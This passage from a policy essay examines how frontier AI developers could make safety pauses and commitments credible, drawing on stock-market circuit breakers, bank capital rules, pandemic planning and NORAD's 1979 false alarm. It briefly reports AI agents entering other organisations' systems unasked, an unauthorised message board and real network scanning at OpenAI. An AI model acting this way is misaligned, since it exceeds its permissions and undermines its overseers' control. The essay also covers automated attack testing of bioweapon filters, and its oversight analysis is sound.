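If a company can detect within a month that a rival has broken a pause, it can risk pausing with a rival it barely trusts. Risk Reports that appear every three to six months are too slow for this. The calculation is also based on a month's head start being worth only a twelfth of a year's. If AI systems were speeding up their own development, the first month could be worth much more, and the companies would need faster detection.

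Reputation can also help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive tries to reward caution. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few such messages, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. If this goodwill raised the payoff from pausing alone from 0 to 1 in the first table, the confidence needed would fall from 67% to 50%. It would still not sustain a pause if winning alone were worth more than pausing together.

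### Public goals in place of promises

For its own plans, Anthropic now relies on its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals that it reports progress on. The goals are not hard commitments, but according to GovAI, Anthropic accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. Results up to October 2026 were mixed.

| Goal | Result |
|---|---|
| Start ambitious "moonshot" security research | Met by April |
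| Report on how data retention affects safeguards | Met in March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| Finish the first phase of the security research | Postponed from May to September, then "broadly" achieved |
| Publish a roadmap for policymakers | Met in July, in Anthropic's view |
| Build internal attack testing that outperforms its bug bounties | Met more than two months early |
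| Check that models follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how they should behave | Partly carried out, then retired |

The attack testing shows the method at its best. Anthropic pays outside hackers to find ways past its biological weapons filters, and it compared their submissions with those of an automated system. Across eight questions and three generations of filters, the system beat the best human submission in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. An outsider could still ask to see the submissions, but the goal was clear enough that failure would have been hard to hide.

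Anthropic's retired alignment goal shows the weakness of such commitments. The company stopped routinely checking a sample of its training data against the constitution because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed, which may be a sensible use of staff time. It also admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It then retired the goal without replacing it, while it considered which alignment goals would be most effective.

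Anthropic says it will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious just because it can't meet the original. But it sets the goals, grades the results and decides when to retire the goals. It publishes every change, so readers can notice a pattern, which they couldn't do with a private plan. The larger problem is that missing a goal has no effect on training. Late safeguards would have stopped the next model under the 2023 pledge, but the roadmap allows Anthropic to train it on schedule and report that the safeguards are late.

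### Making commitments harder to rewrite

A notice period is the simplest remedy. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the notice can be zero days. Ninety days would give employees and customers time to object, but a company that saw the threshold coming six months ahead could still announce the change and be free of the old rule three months before reaching it. A stronger rule would apply a looser version only to models whose training begins after the notice period ends, while letting improvements take effect at once. The company would have to publish each loosening separately, because a rewrite such as version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy can add some duties while removing others.

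Outside approval would help more. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, whether they tighten the policy or weaken it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, but no veto over the policy itself. Requiring the Trust's consent to weaken the policy would be a small further step, but the decision would stay inside Anthropic's own structure, so a rival or a government might not be convinced.

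Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some. They could report that a threshold was close before executives proposed to move it, which would make a convenient rewrite of the commitment more embarrassing. They could also help rivals discover a broken pause sooner, if they were allowed to tell them. Their value depends on who pays them, what they can see and who can dismiss them. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal on funding, access and independence by 15 December 2026.

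Only law takes away a company's power to rewrite the rule. A large enough penalty also removes the need to trust rivals. In the payoff table, a fine worth more than 2 for continuing makes pausing the better choice whatever the rival does, even if winning the race alone is worth 5. Existing laws mostly require frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and let the developers decide much of what it contains.

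Amodei now argues that voluntary action is not enough. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he warns that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public. Although Anthropic dropped its own pledge nine months earlier, his argument is consistent with the reason it gave for doing so. One of his proposals would let authorities block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities pass certain limits without matching progress on safeguards. This would hold every American developer to much of what Anthropic promised on its own in 2023.

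His proposed waiting period shows how much longer a company is willing to wait if its rivals must wait too. The law would require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days. If a rival's capability doubles every four months, it grows by about 8% in 14 days, but by 41% to 67% in 60 to 90 days.

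Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts think Amodei's proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Rep. Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that others worry tighter rules could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards. A legislature can also weaken its own rules when they become expensive, but it has to do so in public and cannot do so quickly.

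Anthropic's roadmap includes a policy framework for targeting the pace of AI development, due on 15 January 2027. The company can meet this commitment by publishing either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one. Amodei's essay makes a proposal more likely. The hard part will be defining the pace in a way a regulator can measure, which Anthropic has struggled to do for its own threshold.

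## How fixed rules misfire

Rules can fail even when nobody weakens them. AI response protocols are too new to have much of a record, but stock exchanges, bank regulators, health ministries and air-defence commands have relied on fixed rules and plans for decades. The rules themselves caused some of these institutions' worst failures, and an AI law that no company could rewrite might have the same faults.

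### China's stock-market circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far in one day, to give investors time to think. China proposed one in September 2015, after the main Shanghai index had fallen by more than 40% that summer, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* Trading would stop for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

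China's circuit breaker took effect on Monday, 4 January 2016, and closed the market that afternoon. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) puts the first halt at about 13:13, after which prices plunged as soon as trading resumed. On Thursday, the market hit both limits and closed by 9:58, less than half an hour after opening, with the Shanghai Composite index down 7.32% (Inquirer, *Chinese stock markets suspended for day after shares fall 7%*, 2016). That time included a 15-minute halt, so investors had traded for at most 13 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule the same evening. By then, share prices had fallen 12% in Shanghai and 15% in Shenzhen since New Year's Eve, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

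Many people blamed a "magnet effect", in which prices move faster towards a limit as they approach it. *New circuit-breaker rules have been tested already*, an article by the consultancy Kapronasia, attributes this to investors who expect a second halt after the first and hurry to sell while they still can. Suppose a fund needs cash. If it waits an hour and the market stays open, it expects a price 1% better. If the market closes first, it will have to sell the next day at a price 4% worse. It should sell at once if the chance of a closure is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Each fund that sells also pushes the index closer to 7%, which raises the chance of a closure for everyone else.

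The evidence for this is mixed. Thursday's collapse was much faster than Monday's, as we would expect if investors had learned what happens after a 5% fall. But they had another reason to sell that week, because a ban on share sales by major shareholders was due to expire on Friday. Some analysts predicted that over 1 trillion yuan of shares would then come onto the market, according to Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017). Economists have since treated the episode as a natural experiment, because the same market traded with the rule and then without it. One analysis of intraday prices found no magnet effect. But the limits were triggered on only two days, which is too few to settle the question even with good data.

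The regulator concluded that the rule had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good. Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) adds that analysts thought the limits were too low and too close together. The regulator dropped the rule. Shine suggested a milder change, which would let people keep trading after a halt but only at the price that had triggered it. That would help a fund that needed cash, if it could find a buyer at that price.

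An AI rule has the same weakness if people can see a trigger coming and gain by acting first. Amodei proposes a waiting period before stronger models are used in research, but a developer could rush its largest experiments through before its model was strong enough to trigger the wait. A limit on new training runs would also reward anyone who started a long run early. The rule should therefore cover work already under way. The problem is easier to control within one company than in a stock market, because a chief executive can forbid the rush. Selling also moves the index that triggers a trading halt, whereas rushed experiments raise a model's score only later, if at all. Nobody can forbid a rush among rival developers, so the Chinese case is a closer match for them.

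### Capital rules for American banks

Prompt corrective action requires US bank regulators to intervene as a bank's capital shrinks. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the public fund that insures them. Congress created the rule in 1991, after critics accused regulators of acting too late in the savings and loan crisis. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011), a review by Congress's audit office, describes five capital categories. The main ratio compares a bank's capital with its assets, weighted by risk, but banks must meet other ratios too.

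| Category | Main capital ratio | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | Regulators may restrict deposits obtained through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stricter measures |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

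The rule was almost untested until 2007 because the economy was strong. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into the lowest three categories, and 270 of them failed. Every one of those failures cost the insurance fund money. Another 25 banks failed without ever entering those categories. Only 30 of the 569 were open and out of trouble at the end of the period. The median loss was 27.7% of assets at failed banks that had gone through the rule's process and 29.1% at those that had not. After allowing for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the process had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

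The main fault was that capital falls late. Borrowers miss payments first, then the bank's earnings drop, and its capital shrinks only when it recognises the losses. At the end of 2007, bad and overdue loans made up 3.2% of assets at banks that later failed, mostly in 2009 and 2010, compared with 1.0% at healthy ones. By the time capital fell enough to signal trouble, many banks were deteriorating too fast for the graded steps to work. Of the 270 that failed, 108 skipped the first of the three lower categories, and nearly half of the 270 failed within two quarters of becoming undercapitalised.

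Regulators were free to act sooner and often knew enough to do so. GAO found that 82.5% of 252 failed banks had been on a watch list, typically for 631 days before they failed. Yet among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, 28% had faced no enforcement action until their last 90 days. That share fell to about 8% for later failures. The capital rule's trigger came too late, although the Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) found that regulators had applied the rule appropriately.

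GAO's comparison probably understates the rule's value. Banks hold extra capital to stay out of the lower categories, and those that survive because of it don't appear among the failures. The 90-day deadline also gives potential buyers time to examine a failing bank, which officials said led to higher bids.

GAO had wanted earlier triggers from the start. In 1991, its *Bank Supervision* called for "tripwires" tied to specific unsafe practices, and in 2011 GAO asked regulators to consider triggers such as the quality of a bank's loans or their concentration in one sector. The regulators formed a working group but decided not to recommend the change to Congress. Officials later argued, reasonably, that the warning signs from past crises might be useless in the next one.

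Then Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, costing the fund an estimated $22.5 billion. According to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024), the capital ratio at the end of 2022 was 12% at Silicon Valley Bank's parent company and 10% at Signature. Examiners had been raising concerns about liquidity and risk management at both banks since 2018, but took their first enforcement action against Signature one day before it failed. Even these failures have not led to a full correction. GAO records that Congress had not acted by February 2026 and that the Federal Reserve was still evaluating its escalation procedures that August.

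AI protocols have the same weakness when they wait for a late symptom. OpenAI's lagging indicator for self-improvement requires several months of very fast progress, and most incident laws set deadlines that begin only after someone has suffered harm. The unauthorised message board that OpenAI staff noticed in May 2026 was an early sign, like an overdue loan, and should have started a response. But AI developers have less to work with than bank regulators. Banks report their capital every quarter under an accounting definition, and GAO could check its proposed early signs against 295 bank failures. AI capability has no agreed definition, and there is no comparable set of AI disasters to show which early signs matter.

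### Britain's influenza plan and Exercise Cygnus

When Covid-19 arrived, the United Kingdom's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. The government virtually abandoned it straight away. Many people in 2019 had thought the country was among the best prepared for a pandemic, but *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the public Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes that it had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

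The choice of disease affected what the government had ready. Planners had paid too little attention to stopping a virus from spreading, and they had no test, trace and isolate system that could expand quickly. Britain gave up community testing in spring 2020, just as Covid was starting to spread quickly, according to the BBC's *How the UK planned for the wrong pandemic*. On 23 March, the government ordered people to stay at home, which Hallett calls previously unimaginable.

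Experts had long recognised the danger of influenza, so planning for it was sensible, but Britain made the mistake of planning for nothing else. Hallett says only that a better plan might have spared the country some of the human and financial losses. Jeremy Hunt, health secretary from 2012 to 2018, made a stronger claim, which nobody can now test, when he told the Inquiry that Britain could even have avoided the first lockdown by learning from other countries.

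In 2016, the British government rehearsed for an H2N2 influenza pandemic in a three-day simulation called Exercise Cygnus, which The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* describes. The exercise's final report found that Britain's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic. The government withheld the lessons from local authorities, according to Peters, in *Lloyd*. By June 2020, it had completed only eight of the 22 recommendations. The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans* blames part of the delay on planning for a no-deal Brexit, which took priority.

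Cygnus worked as an exercise because it found real gaps, but most of the 22 fixes were never made. Even making all of them might not have corrected the biggest fault, which was the lack of a plan for other diseases. A simulated influenza pandemic can show that an influenza plan lacks staff or equipment, but it is unlikely to show that the country needs a plan for another disease. Other exercises in the 2010s did simulate coronavirus outbreaks, so the government had a chance to discover that need.

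Most of the proposed corrections address unfinished work. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years and an independent statutory body to oversee preparedness. Governments should publish their findings within three months of an exercise and an action plan within six, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. They should also keep all plans and exercise reports in one online archive. These deadlines would have exposed the neglect of Cygnus by 2017, but repeating an influenza exercise every three years would not have corrected the choice of disease.

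Frontier safety policies name particular dangers too, mainly biological weapons, hacking and automated research. Most of the pauses in 2026 began with a different problem, AI agents entering other organisations' systems without being told to. An exercise that starts with a policy's own thresholds will miss such gaps, so developers should sometimes rehearse an event that no threshold covers. Unlike a health ministry facing an unidentified virus, a developer can disconnect a misbehaving model without knowing the cause. A few general stop orders can therefore cover many events that nobody predicted, as long as the developer still controls every copy of the model.

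### The missile alarm of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) falsely showed a mass missile attack on the United States. According to an official report in the National Security Archive, the immediate cause was a test attack scenario accidentally fed into the live warning system. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a technician who loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The system automatically passed the warning to other command centres, as it was designed to do.

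In response, missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The test data ran for three minutes, and NORAD needed eight to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The Union of Concerned Scientists says leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes because satellite data showed no incoming missiles.

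Two features of the system had made this check possible. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor and radars track the missile itself, so one fault is unlikely to cause a false warning from both. People also had to agree before the response could go further. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate report, describes three stages. Duty officers first discuss the data. If the threat looks possible, more senior officers join them and order steps to protect the forces. Only the third stage involves the president. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 147 first-stage conferences about possible threats to North America. Four incidents reached the second stage, and none reached the third.

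Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked, because people recognised the errors before doing anything irreversible. That is fair, but the system must also work in a real attack. They asked whether the same staff could have handled one that began with stray data, and had no answer. Officers who have seen 147 suspected threats prove false will find it harder to believe the next one.

NORAD spent four months investigating the alarm and then moved software testing to a separate site. Officials approved the new facility in less than two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. Before it opened, a different fault caused two more false alerts. NORAD constantly checked its lines by sending a message with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980, a faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD then removed the missile count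 from the test message. Duty officers at the bomber command also had to check most warnings against data straight from the sensors before alerting crews. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* judged that these changes should prevent a repeat of both errors. However, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defence Secretary Harold Brown had told President Carter that false warnings of some kind were virtually inevitable.

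An AI developer that runs simulated attacks can treat a test as a real attack or dismiss real activity because it came from a test. NORAD's computers presented a test as an attack, while OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026 dismissed real scanning of the company's network because it came from a test. Separate networks and a fixed list of permitted targets would help with both problems. But developers lack NORAD's best safeguard, because they have no second instrument that measures capability in a physically different way and gives a result within minutes. Their false alarms are less dangerous, however, because a pause in training gives a rival no reason to fear an attack. The Soviet leadership complained to Washington about the "extreme danger" of false alarms like NORAD's, since preparations to survive an attack can look like preparations to launch one.

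### Corrections and their side effects

The banking case supports using several measures, so that one late indicator cannot delay the response. How well this works depends heavily on how the protocol combines them. Suppose a developer has five independent tests, each with a 2.3% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real jump.

| When the trigger is met | False alarm in one round | Chance of detecting a real jump |
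|---|---|---|
| A single test is positive | 2.3% | 80% |
| Any of the five is positive | 11% | Over 99.9% |
| At least two of the five are positive | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| All five are positive | Almost never | 33% |

Requiring two of the five tests looks best here, but only because the tests are independent. The rule could also miss a danger that only one test measures, such as a jump in biological skill with no change in hacking. A test for a severe danger should therefore be able to set off the trigger alone, even though this brings back some false alarms. Using more tests also gives managers more results to dispute.

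Graded steps let an organisation respond before it is certain, as the Strategic Air Command did in 1979 when its bomber crews boarded their aircraft without taking off. The Chinese and American failures are both reasons to space the steps widely. China's close limits may have encouraged investors to sell, and falling banks in the United States skipped whole categories. If a measure doubles every four months and is tested quarterly, it grows about 1.7-fold between tests, so a developer will often skip steps that are closer together than that. But if the top step stays where it is, wider spacing lowers the first one, which will then interrupt more harmless work. A protocol also has to let staff go straight to the strongest response, or they may lose time working through the milder ones.

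Independent confirmation stopped the 1979 alarm, but it can also suppress a true one. If the developer's test and an outsider's test each independently detect 80% of real jumps, a rule that acts only when both agree will miss 36% of them, compared with 20% for one test alone. The protocol in the break-in example avoids this because training stops at the first signal and the outside test affects only the decision to restart. The outsider also needs separate tasks and software, which take time to build, so the developer has to pay for them before any alarm.

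A three-year expiry date would have forced Britain to review its 2011 strategy at least twice before Covid arrived, but the same advisers might still have renewed it. Hallett found that "groupthink" often undermined the advice ministers received, so a review needs outsiders whose task is to propose events that the plan leaves out. The old plan should also stay in force until a new one replaces it, so that a late review doesn't leave the organisation without a plan.

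Reviewing a rule in the middle of a crisis also risks removing it too hastily. China's regulator suspended its circuit breaker on the evening of the second closure, before anyone could have studied the trades properly. An AI protocol could limit such a suspension to 30 days, after which the rule would return unless an outside body had approved a replacement. The developer would then have to repair the rule or defend its removal. But if the repair took longer than 30 days, the faulty rule would come back into force.
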